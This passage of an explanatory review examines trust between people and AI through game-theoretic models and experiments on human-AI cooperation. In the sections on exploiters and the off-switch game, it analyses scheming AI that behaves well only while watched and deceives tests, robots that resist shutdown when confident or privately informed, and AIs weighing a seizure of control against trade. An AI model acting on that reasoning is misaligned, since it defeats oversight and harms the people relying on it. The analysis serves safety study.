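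How much the exploiter gains depends on how often the trusting player checks. He earns 2 points a round until she catches him and nothing afterwards. If she checks one round in four, she catches him after about four rounds, so the betrayal earns him 8 points. He could have earned about 44 by cooperating for the remaining 47 rounds. But if she checks only one round in fifty, he can expect about 31 profitable rounds before she catches him or the game ends, which earns him 61 points, compared with 47 for staying honest. The trusting strategy therefore did best at an intermediate rate of checking. When checking lowered a player's score only slightly and trusting players rarely checked, allowing trusting strategies into the population reduced cooperation.

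The stakes have a similar effect. In shorter games, averaging 20 rounds, trust spread when the stakes were moderate. When they were tiny, checking on a partner reduced payoffs by more than cooperation added, and players who always defected won. When Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 1,000, exploiters dominated because too few rounds remained after a betrayal for honest players to recover their losses. Longer games restored trust even at high stakes. The model probably favors exploiters too much in one respect, because it assumes they know exactly when their partner stops checking. Han and colleagues call this the worst case and suggest that users shouldn't reveal their threshold. But a company that logs everything its customers do may still be able to estimate it.

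Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, extended the model beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma to measure trust separately from the cooperative act. In the standard Trust Game, one person sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to return. Researchers treat the amount sent as a measure of trust, but sending money is also an act of cooperation, so they can't use the game to test whether trust causes cooperation. In the new model, a player can cooperate without trust by checking every round. Because players who always defect never check, the measure counts players as trusting only if they check less after good experience.

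Trust was common in all the games studied, but it didn't always increase cooperation. It did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strong. In the Stag Hunt, it made little difference if nobody made mistakes, because reciprocators only have to get cooperation started. Players who cooperate unconditionally and never check on their partners then take over.

When players sometimes defected by accident, trust raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt as well, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it helped most when 2–3% of moves were mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the pair may lose many rounds of cooperation. A trusting player checks only some rounds, so she often misses the mistake and keeps cooperating. When Perret and colleagues cut the checking rate from one round in four to one in twenty-five, cooperation rose in the Stag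 Hunt but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A user can therefore check an AI system less often when she and its maker want the same result than when the maker profits from misleading her.

Perret and colleagues compare their exploiter to a scheming AI, which behaves well while its developers are watching and pursues other aims once they relax their oversight. They note that in their model the threshold and the checking rate are fixed, trust can't recover once lost, and all players have the same abilities. An AI system might check its human partner with almost no effort and predict when that partner will stop checking it.

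Both models draw the two players from a single population, which doesn't fit a company and its customers. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models developers and users as separate populations. Developers either build safely, which costs extra, or build unsafely and risk a penalty. Users can adopt the product always, never, or depending on what they find when they check.

Suppose a developer earns 10 for each round in which a user adopts its product, safety costs 3 a round, and there is no penalty for building unsafely. If users always adopt, an unsafe developer earns 10 a round and a safe one earns 7. If users check every round, an unsafe developer makes one sale and loses the customer, so over 50 rounds it earns 10, compared with 350 for a safe developer. Once every developer is safe, however, checking has a cost and no benefit, so users who don't check do better and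 become more common. Building unsafely then becomes more profitable again unless the penalty is more than 3.

Bashir and colleagues find that the system settles into one of three states: unsafe products that nobody adopts, unsafe products that nearly everyone adopts, and safe products that nearly everyone adopts. The third state requires a penalty larger than the extra cost of safety, and a cost of checking low enough that users check at least occasionally. Developers in this model are either always safe or always unsafe, so it leaves out those who build safe products until users check less and then cut corners. Including them would presumably make continued checking more important.

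### How long a record has to be

Han and colleagues tried several thresholds and got similar results, but they didn't derive the right one. A simple calculation can. Suppose a person gives an AI system a series of similar tasks. She starts out knowing nothing about its failure rate $f$, so that every value between 0 and 1 seems equally likely to her. After $n$ successes and no failures, the probability of each value is proportional to $(1-f)^n$, and the failure rate she should expect is

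$$\frac{\int_0^1 f(1-f)^n\,df}{\int_0^1 (1-f)^n\,df} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives one half before the first task and one tenth after eight successes.

Suppose that checking a task costs 1 and always catches a failure, and that an unchecked failure costs 100. Skipping the check then has an expected cost of $100/(n+2)$. This equals the cost of checking after 98 successes and falls below it after 99, when checking is no longer worthwhile. If an unchecked failure costs 10,000, that point comes after 9,999 successes. At twenty tasks a day, she would reach the first threshold in about a working week and the second in about two working years.

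Outside evidence shortens the wait. If a published test on 50 tasks like hers showed no failures, she can count those as her first 50 successes. The rule accounts only for the next task. Somebody with thousands of tasks ahead should keep checking for longer than the rule requires, because a check may reveal a fault that would otherwise cause repeated losses.

This assumes the tasks are similar. If one task in a hundred is much harder than the rest, a run of 99 successes contains about one hard task. She has then seen only one success on hard tasks, so their expected failure rate is a third and her expected loss is 33 on each one she doesn't check. If she can tell the hard tasks from the easy ones, she should keep checking the hard ones and stop checking the rest.

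The successes must also be independent. Ninety-nine invoices from the same supplier in the same format may amount to little more than one test, because a system that can read one can read the rest. After an update to the model, she may have to start counting again.

The last assumption, that the system behaves the same unwatched, does the most damage when it fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance at the outset that the system is an exploiter, which never fails while she checks and starts failing when she stops. Otherwise it's an ordinary system with an unknown failure rate. The exploiter is certain to produce 99 successes in a row. An ordinary system, if every failure rate is equally likely, has a 1% chance of doing so. After 99 successes, the probability that she has an exploiter is

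$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99\times 0.01} \approx 0.50.$$

That figure is extreme because the calculation assumes that most ordinary systems are bad at the job. If ordinary systems fail only once in a hundred tasks, the probability that the system is deceptive rises from 1% to just under 3%. It rises in both cases because a perfect record is evidence against incompetence but not against deception, so a longer trial of the same kind would not solve the problem.

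Random checks that the system can't anticipate work better. If she checks one task in twenty, an exploiter that fails every time will have 19 undetected failures on average before she catches it. She loses 1,900 from those failures in the first example and 190,000 in the second, which suggests that more checking is justified in the second. An exploiter that fails on only one task in a hundred is much harder to catch, because a check will coincide with a failure only about once in 2,000 tasks.

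### Machines that are unsure what people want

Exploiters cause trouble because they have aims of their own. Some researchers have instead modelled a robot whose only aim is to do what the person wants, though it doesn't yet know what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formally defines what researchers now call an *assistance game*. As in the model of obedience by Milli and colleagues, the person and the robot share one reward, which depends on a quantity that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of that quantity. Both gain when the robot acts on the right value, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though nobody has programmed either as a goal.

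Trust in such a machine would come from knowing how its designers built it and wouldn't require a long track record. This is one meaning of "intrinsic trust."

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, examines whether a robot like this would let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan and moves first. It can act immediately without her approval, switch itself off, or wait while she decides whether to allow the plan. Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

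| The robot's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for her decision | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot scores 4 points more by waiting for the human's decision than by acting, because she stops the bad plans. It leaves its off switch alone because she has information it lacks, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying her.

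But the human may mistakenly block a good plan or allow a bad one. If she does so with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$. When $e$ exceeds 0.4, this is less than the 2 points from acting. If a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, waiting beats acting only when her error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the plan is bad. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the game to two probabilities, one describing which action is better and the other whether the human acts rationally.

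In the off-switch game, a robot that is 99% sure of its plan should bypass any person who errs more than once in a hundred decisions. As the robot learns what the person wants, it becomes surer and has less reason to wait. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a robot that is too certain has little incentive to defer to a fallible person, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

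This loss of deference isn't a failure by the model's own standard, because if the robot is right to be 99% sure, she too does better when it acts. But its confidence may be misplaced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises Ryan Carey's objection that a machine with wrong initial assumptions about the person's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. As in the model of Milli and colleagues, it would mistake her corrections for errors, so the switch is least reliable when the robot's assumptions are wrong and she most needs to use it.

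Designers can reduce the risk of a robot misreading people by choosing the safer of two errors. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares people who simply do what they want with people who act to teach the robot. A robot can mistake either kind for the other. The paper proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes a teacher's actions at face value does better than one that looks for lessons in the actions of somebody who isn't teaching. This favours robots that read less into what people do, though it doesn't help when the designers have left out something the person values.

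A correct model of the person isn't always enough either. The inventors of the off-switch game pointed out that a robot that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its switch, gather that information, and then decide. Garber and colleagues (2025) studied a version in which the robot and the person each see things the other doesn't. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that private information can lead even a robot with the right aims to resist shutdown. In the example above, if the robot has seen evidence that makes it 95% sure of the plan, and the person, who hasn't seen it, errs one time in ten, then acting is worth 9 and waiting 8.5, so the robot does better by acting. This situation will arise more often as AI systems know more that people don't.

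*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds with a design in which deference no longer depends on uncertainty. The machine gets a small set of separate values, including a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works. The paper claims to prove that these values are enough to keep the machine correctable in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game. The drawback is that the machine will sometimes let people stop a plan that would have helped them. That seems acceptable while nobody can verify what information the machine has. But trust then depends on whether the developers succeeded in installing those values, which the proof assumes.

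According to *The Veto Variable*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that training an AI system by rewarding deference and penalising the avoidance of shutdown could make it settle into accepting correction. A developer could test this hypothesis, but an exploiter, a system that defers only when it detects a test, would collect the same rewards.

Other critics think the game itself is set up wrongly. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that in an earlier version the robot never learns the person's preferences, although learning them from her behaviour is the point of an assistance game. The paper instead treats her behaviour as a signal and examines how a cost of sending messages changes the best strategy.

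For years, people also doubted that assistance games were practical, because they are hard to solve with more than a few possible goals. *The Oversight Game* credits a 2025 system, AssistanceZero, as the first method that scales. It helped people in the building game Minecraft, with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. This is a serious answer to the doubt about computing power, but the designers of a block world can specify every goal a player might have, and nobody has such a list for a patient or a customer.

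### Rules and contracts

Rules set from outside a relationship can also produce cooperation. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody can gain by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to her. The seller gets honest bids without needing to trust the bidders.

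A fine can make cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even in a single round. With the payoffs of Anwar and Georgalos, a player gains 7 by defecting on a cooperator, so a fine above 7 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Defecting on a defector gains a player 17, so a fine above 17 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. If inspectors catch only one defection in four, the fines must exceed 28 and 68. Such rules still require monitoring, but they let an inspector do it for everyone. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) surveys models that include legal and coercive enforcement, and emphasises that cooperation depends on what people can find out about each other and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

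Some theorists doubt that outside rules can have much effect on autonomous machines. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Burgess (2026) treats cooperation as an exchange of promises. No agent can make a promise on another's behalf, and an offer has an effect only if the other agent accepts it. Burgess concludes that responsibility lies with the receiver. On this view, a user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot chose to depend on it and could have arranged a second source. This is sound advice for users but a poor rule for deciding who bears the losses, because in the model of Bashir and colleagues, a developer earns more by building unsafely when users trust it and it faces no penalty.

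Fines and damages also work only on someone who has something to lose. As long as an AI system acts for a company, the company can lose money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AIs with their own long-term aims, different from ours, would by default be in a Prisoner's Dilemma with humanity. Each side would do best to disable the other first, although both would lose heavily from the conflict.

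Salib and Goldstein propose giving these AIs the basic legal rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI that can keep what it earns and enforce a bargain can trade with people in small steps over a long period, and conflict would put all that future trade at risk. The argument relies on repeated play, with courts making each step safer. Salib and Goldstein think that a right not to suffer needless harm would do little by itself, because it creates no gains from trade. Their case rests on human safety, so it doesn't require anyone to decide whether AIs have welfare.

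A hypothetical example shows how the argument depends on the AI's chance of seizing control. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 10 a year to the AI and has a 95% chance of continuing each year, for an expected total of 200. Seizing control would be worth 1,000 if it worked and nothing if it failed. With a 10% chance of success, an attack has an expected value of 100, so the AI does better to trade. At 30%, the expected value rises to 300, and the contracts are no longer enough to deter it.

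This is the main weakness of the proposal, since the chance of success would presumably grow as AI systems improve. The gains from trade might also shrink. By the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in 2024 against taking comfort in this principle, because it shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that trading with people is better than taking their land and energy.

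The rights could also speed up the shift in power. An AI that owns property can buy computing power, hire people and pay for lobbying, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans losing influence in this way. Supporters can answer that AIs with no legal way to get what they want have more reason to take it by force, and that legislators could limit what AIs may own. But the stricter those limits are, and the easier they are to tighten later, the less an AI can expect to gain from keeping the peace. A legislature that grants these rights can also repeal them, which gives an AI reason to doubt that humans will keep their side of any bargain.

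Contracts with AIs also raise a problem of identity. A court that awards damages against an AI has to know which system owes them, but if the AI has copied itself or its developer has retrained it since the contract was signed, the system before the court may not be the one that signed. Corporations also change their staff and owners, and the law handles this by assigning debts to a registered entity with assets. Something similar might work for AIs if registration could stop a system from moving its assets to a copy before the judgment.

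## Experiments with one person and one machine

Formal models can show when people would benefit from cooperating with a machine, but not whether they will cooperate when they know their partner is a machine. To find out, experimenters have people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games for real money, some against another person and some against a program. In many of these experiments, people have cooperated less with the program, which Jean-François Bonnefon, Iyad Rahwan and Azim Shariff call the *machine penalty*. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which concluded that people behave more selfishly towards such players and try to exploit them.

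### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to defect, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of that. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tried to separate these explanations. About a thousand American participants each played one of four games, once and without communication, and said what they expected their partner to do. The AI agent cooperated as often as people had in the same position. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that its developers meant it to reason much as humans do.

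In this version of the Trust Game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with none for her partner. Chicken is like the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player does better to cooperate if her partner is going to defect.

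| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust Game, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. Behaviour differed significantly in three rows, and in all three a player who expects cooperation earns more by defecting. The gap was widest for the second player in the Trust Game, who already knew that her partner had cooperated. In the other two rows, a player who expects cooperation earns more by cooperating, and people cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person. The Stag Hunt results also rule out a simple wish to beat the machine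 as the explanation. Few people defected in that game, although defecting on a cooperator leaves the partner with nothing while cutting the defector's own payoff from 100 to 50.

Participants reported guilt after exploiting a person but not after exploiting the AI. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher, said in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that self-driving cars will cause their own traffic jams if no driver ever lets them in.

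The lack of guilt may be reasonable. The introduction participants read mentioned points the AI could earn, but no person who would receive them. Someone who takes 100 points instead of 70 when playing with a program may have hurt nobody, and Karpus and colleagues accept that exploiting a machine without feelings can be the rational choice. A third of the second players cooperated with the AI, and at two cents a point, each gave up 60 cents to be fair to a program.

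The penalty also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust Game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, about 41% cooperated, whether their partner was a person or an AI. Among second players in the Trust Game, 66% cooperated with a person and 56% with the AI. This gap wasn't significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference. The size of the second players' penalty did differ significantly between Japan and the United States. Japanese participants who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among Americans. If the penalty comes from how people feel about exploiting a machine, it could change as those feelings change.

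### When the machine plays for a person

Exploiting a machine is harder to excuse if a person loses money as a result. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had an early version of ChatGPT make decisions for participants, who kept whatever money it earned. In their main experiment, 2,905 people recruited online in Britain played five games once each, without chat or feedback. In the treatments that disclosed the AI, each participant made two choices per game, one to apply if the partner decided personally and one to apply if ChatGPT decided for the partner.

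The penalty was smaller than in the American data but appeared in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 56% of participants cooperated when a person made their partner's decision and 49% when ChatGPT did. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation fell from 76% to 70%. The share who trusted their partner with money in the Trust Game fell from 74% to 62%. In a coordination game, where both players earned more if they named the same planet, the share choosing the most popular planet fell from 69% to 60%.

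Exploitation can't explain the last three of these results, since nobody gains by missing a match or by hunting hare when the partner hunts the stag. The likelier cause is doubt about what ChatGPT would do, as participants rated the AI slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than people. This conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' findings on expectations, perhaps partly because they described their agent as humanlike, while Dvorak and colleagues used a product that many participants had heard of and about half had tried. Asking people to choose for a human and a machine side by side may also encourage them to treat the two differently. But that can't be the only reason, because the American participants faced only one kind of partner and showed a larger gap.

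The doubt was partly mistaken. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, although it rarely picked the popular planet. Always cooperating helped the pair but not the person it played for. Mutual cooperation paid 5 each and mutual defection 3 each, while a lone defector got 8 and the partner 1. At the observed rates, somebody facing ChatGPT could expect about 6.5, and the person behind ChatGPT

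$$0.49\times 5 + 0.51\times 1 \approx 3.0,$$

compared with about 4.4 for each of two people deciding for themselves. A user whose assistant cooperates unconditionally with strangers, and whose strangers know it is an assistant, ends up no better off than if everyone had defected.

Two other studies suggest that people don't treat a machine simply as a substitute for its user. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis also reported in 2025 that people cooperate less when they know they face an AI. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary of the work, people's concern for the other side's payoff differed systematically between machines and humans even when the payoffs were identical. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used two games about dividing money to show that people hold different social norms for humans and for language models acting on their behalf.

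### The cost of disclosure

If people cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, a designer can raise cooperation by not telling them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues described this as a trade-off between transparency and efficiency in a 2019 paper. Karpus and colleagues report that algorithms can learn to get people to cooperate over repeated rounds, but that this cooperation collapses once people know they are playing with an algorithm.

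In the British experiment, some participants knew only that their partner might have delegated the decision to ChatGPT. These participants expected delegation to be common, and their partners did delegate 41% of decisions, but the participants still behaved as if they were facing a person. Suspicion alone doesn't seem to trigger the penalty. People also delegated slightly more when nobody would find out (41% against 38%), so a rule requiring disclosure would work against users' own incentives.

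People often struggle to tell a machine's decisions from a human's. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 other people pairs of decisions, one made by a human and one by ChatGPT, and paid them for identifying ChatGPT's. They were right 56% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because ChatGPT never defected, and did no better than chance in the other games. ChatGPT was easier to identify from its written reasons, which were more technical than the humans'.

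The efficiency argument for secrecy is weaker than it looks, though, because the cooperation depends on a false belief, and people who discover the deception may cooperate less with everyone they meet online. Dvorak and colleagues would keep disclosure and add measures that give people grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

### Nineteen canned messages

Another way to avoid the trade-off would be to let a disclosed machine talk. An algorithm called S# was an early attempt to build a machine that could win cooperation with words. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Communications* in 2018) first compared 25 existing algorithms across many two-player games. Only S++ did well on every measure when playing other programs, but it failed to establish steady cooperation with people. The researchers attributed this failure to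 its inability to send or read signals.

S# is S++ with messages added. Before a game, it uses the rules to compute a set of simple strategies, called experts, and estimates the most that each could earn. It compares these estimates with an aspiration level, the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It sets aside the experts that can't reach this level and, where possible, those that conflict with its partner's latest proposal. Then it picks one of the remaining experts, sends messages that fit that expert's strategy, follows the strategy for several rounds, and adjusts its aspiration level based on what it earned. The messages come from a fixed list of 19, which includes proposals, praise and threats.

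In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each other and with S#. People who could communicate had to use the same 19 messages. Mutual cooperation was infrequent without messages and roughly doubled with them, in both kinds of pair. S# used more threats and people used more praise, but participants rated the communication about equally useful.

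Crandall and colleagues found two reasons why pairs of S# cooperated more than pairs of people. Once cooperation was established, S# kept cooperating, while many people broke it off and almost always lost by doing so. S# also usually did what it said it would, unlike a sizeable share of the people, because its messages came from the plan it was about to follow. The researchers estimated that people as loyal and honest as S# would have cooperated nearly as much.

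Later writers, including Anwar and Georgalos, cite this experiment as evidence that communication can make people cooperate as readily with machines as with other people. But the computer screen hid the partner's identity, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. The experiment therefore shows that a fairly simple program can get people to cooperate by communicating with them, but not that it can do so when they know it is a program.

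### Chatting with a known machine

In 2026, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants at two British universities each play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, with an 80% chance of the game continuing after each round. One group played with other participants and changed partners for each game. Everyone else played with a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, which had no memory of earlier games, and the instructions told them their partner was an AI chatbot. The treatments differed in whether and when the players could chat in their own words.

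| Partner and chat | Participants | Laboratory | Cooperation, all rounds | Cooperation, last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 54 | Birmingham | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 72 | Lancaster | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 54 | Lancaster | 85% | 83% |
| Person, chat before every round | 54 | Birmingham | 76% | 80% |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, starting with the first move. Further conversations had no measurable additional effect. In Dvorak and Fehrler's earlier experiment between humans, cooperation was about 11 points higher when people chatted before every round than when they chatted only once. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair a relationship after somebody defects, and that little repair was needed with GPT-5.2. It cooperated on its first move in at least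 about 90% of games in every treatment and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases.

When they could chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 about 8 points more than with another person. The difference was of borderline statistical significance and shrank to 3 points by the last three games. These results suggest that people cooperated no less with the machine than with a human partner.

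Both headline comparisons are between different laboratories, which makes them harder to interpret. The treatments in which people chatted with GPT-5.2 took place in Lancaster, and the other two took place in Birmingham because the researchers had run out of volunteers in Lancaster. Only the comparison between one chat and many was made within a single laboratory. The effect of chat is probably real, since two groups of British undergraduates are unlikely to differ by 35 points because of location alone. The 8-point difference could easily be due to location. It could also be due to the length of the chats, since people had 120 seconds a round with the AI, to allow for its delays, and only 40 with each other.

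### Tit-for-tat with people, unconditional cooperation with the AI

The partner seemed to affect how people cooperated as well as how much. Researchers can see a player's moves but not the rule behind them, so Anwar and Georgalos estimated which mixture of six candidate rules best fit the moves, assuming that players sometimes make mistakes. Without chat, the estimate was 40% constant defection and 40% grim trigger. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common rule against a person, at 40%, but was absent against GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation was the most common rule against GPT-5.2, also at 40%, compared with 15% against a person.

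Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all produce the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of the rounds in this treatment came after a defection. A participant who would have retaliated at once had almost no chance to show it, so the data can't establish that people trust the machine so fully that they stop defending themselves. The fall in tit-for-tat is clearly significant, but the rise in unconditional cooperation isn't quite (p = 0.062), and some of the remaining players seem to have followed other conditional rules.

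Anwar and Georgalos also compared what the players said with what they did next. Players who had promised to cooperate if their partner did went on to cooperate in 94–98% of cases when the partner had cooperated or the game was just starting. When a player had threatened to punish defection and the partner had defected in the previous round, the player carried out the threat in only 50% of 108 cases. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants keep their promises but mostly bluff when they threaten.

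Those figures combine both speakers, but GPT-5.2 made nearly all the threats and conditional promises. With chat before every round, 64% of its turns in the conversation contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of the participants' turns. The gap therefore mainly reflects the behavior of GPT-5.2, which cooperated when it had said it would and often did not retaliate after a defection. Some of those threats may not have been bluffs, because GPT-5.2 could warn that it would punish the next defection and still cooperate in the current round.

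There is less evidence on people's own honesty. In the same treatment, participants stated a definite rule to GPT-5.2 only 26 times and followed it 22 times. Chat between humans was brief, with a typical contribution of two words. In those pairings, 85% cooperated after a message containing a commitment and 78% after one without. The difference is modest, and people who already meant to cooperate may have been more willing to say so.

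### Why the results clash

One difference between these experiments is the number of rounds. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always earns a person less than defecting, so the game tests whether she will give up money for her partner's sake. In a repeated game against a partner that retaliates, cooperation is profitable. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, someone who always cooperates with a tit-for-tat player can expect £3.60 more per game than someone who always defects. A participant could feel nothing for GPT-5.2 and still cooperate every time. The 85% therefore doesn't contradict the American finding that people feel free to exploit a machine when it costs them nothing.

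But repetition alone isn't enough. The participants who couldn't chat had the same incentives and cooperated in only half their rounds, which often left them worse off. They may not have known that GPT-5.2 would both cooperate and retaliate. Some learned this by playing, and the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three, a small case of earned trust. Participants who could chat learned how GPT-5.2 would respond before their first move, because it stated an identifiable rule in 98% of its pre-game chats.

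Communication may do more than convey a rule. Anwar and Georgalos mention work by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication raised cooperation with language models even in a single round, where players can't retaliate. They also cite an experiment by Bogliacino and colleagues in which people believed an AI's individual promises less than a human's, though overall trust was similar. Karpus and colleagues describe a talking robot, identified as a robot, that achieved more efficient cooperation with people than people achieved with each other, although people still cooperated less with the robot than with each other. Conversation clearly raises cooperation with machines, but it is less certain whether it removes the penalty, people's lower cooperation with machines than with other people.

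The 2026 experiment can't settle that, because no pairs of humans played without chat. Anwar and Georgalos write that the penalty disappears with communication, but they did not measure whether their participants showed one without it. The nearest comparison is with Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs, who cooperated in 26% of rounds without chat, well below the 49% with GPT-5.2. Those pairs had a harder task, since one move in ten registered wrongly, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the type of partner affects cooperation. A clean test would need to compare human and AI partners, each with and without chat, in one laboratory.

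The age of the machines probably matters less than it seems. The American second players in the Trust Game already knew that the machine had cooperated, and a better program could hardly have treated them better. The other players in the single-round experiments had to choose without knowing what their partner did, so a better program could have changed their behaviour only through its reputation. Reputations may well have improved since the early days of ChatGPT. But Dvorak and colleagues found no significantly smaller penalty among people who had already used ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity reduces it.

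Differences in stakes don't explain the conflicting results either, since defecting on a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma gained an American participant 60 cents and a British student 56 pence. Both sums are small, and none of these experiments shows what people would do if a machine's cooperation were worth a month's pay.

### Differences between models

GPT-5.2's tendency to open with cooperation accounted for much of the 2026 result, and other models behave very differently. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. The models played similarly in games of coordination and pure competition, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5% (Claude Opus 4.6). People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round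 experiments.

Cooperation was more closely associated with which company made a model than with the model's size or reasoning ability, but the differences between companies could reverse with new versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57% over a few generations. A person with good reason to trust one version may therefore be wrong to trust the next.

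Average rates also don't show when a model defects. In games announced in advance to last ten rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its choices through the ninth round but never in the tenth. Gemini's pattern resembles the exploiter in the model of Han and colleagues, which behaves well only as long as a betrayal would leave it worse off. An experiment with no known last round, like that of Anwar and Georgalos, wouldn't reveal this difference.

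de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, studied what models respond to. They ran 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners that varied in reputation, in generosity, and in the facial expression shown after each round. Older models such as GPT-4o responded to all three. A partner who looked pleased after mutual cooperation got more of it than one who looked pleased after cheating. Newer models, GPT-5.2 among them, relied mainly on what the partner did and on its reputation, and gave expressions a more conditional role. The newer models also cooperated almost uniformly in a game where cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does, a test on which the older ones had been less consistent. They still differed in the last round, where some kept cooperating and others systematically defected.

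Instructions can affect a chatbot's decisions more than the choice of model does. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had three older chatbots play trust games and told some of them to act as selfish or unselfish players. These personas changed the chatbots' decisions more than switching between models or games did. Anwar and Georgalos used one model with one fixed set of instructions, so their results may not hold if, for example, a shop deploys the same model with orders to bargain hard.

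None of this work had people play against the models, so it doesn't show how much human cooperation would change. But the payoffs strongly suggest that it would fall against a partner that always defects. Even a cautious cooperator who plays grim trigger earns less against such a partner than someone who defects from the start, so people who met one seven times would have good reason to stop cooperating, whatever it said in the chat. The 85% is best read as cooperation with a machine that announces a fair rule and keeps to it.

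### What the games leave out

After each round, the players in the 2026 experiment were automatically told exactly what their partner had done, unlike the customer whose chatbot recommends a kettle. The games therefore measure whether people trust a partner enough to risk a loss, but not whether they trust it enough to check less often, since players never needed to check. Willingness to risk a loss is only part of what the white paper by Bertino and colleagues was about.

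These games also hardly test ability, one of the three grounds for trust that Mayer and colleagues identified, because the payoff table fixes which choice is cooperative and even a very simple program can make it. A triage nurse, by contrast, worries mostly that the system will make a mistake, not that it will cheat her. Players also can't leave a bad partner, whereas a customer can switch companies, and the threat of leaving may discipline a company more than any retaliation inside a game.

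The biggest gap between these experiments and commercial use is on the machine's side. The researchers who wrote GPT-5.2's instructions earned nothing when it defected, but a seller would profit from its chatbot's defections. The seller could give the chatbot the same friendly opening and clear promise, and have it defect wherever customers can't see. In these experiments, every defection appeared on the screen before the next move, so the results don't show how long people would keep cooperating with a machine whose defections they couldn't see.

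## Experiments with groups of people and machines

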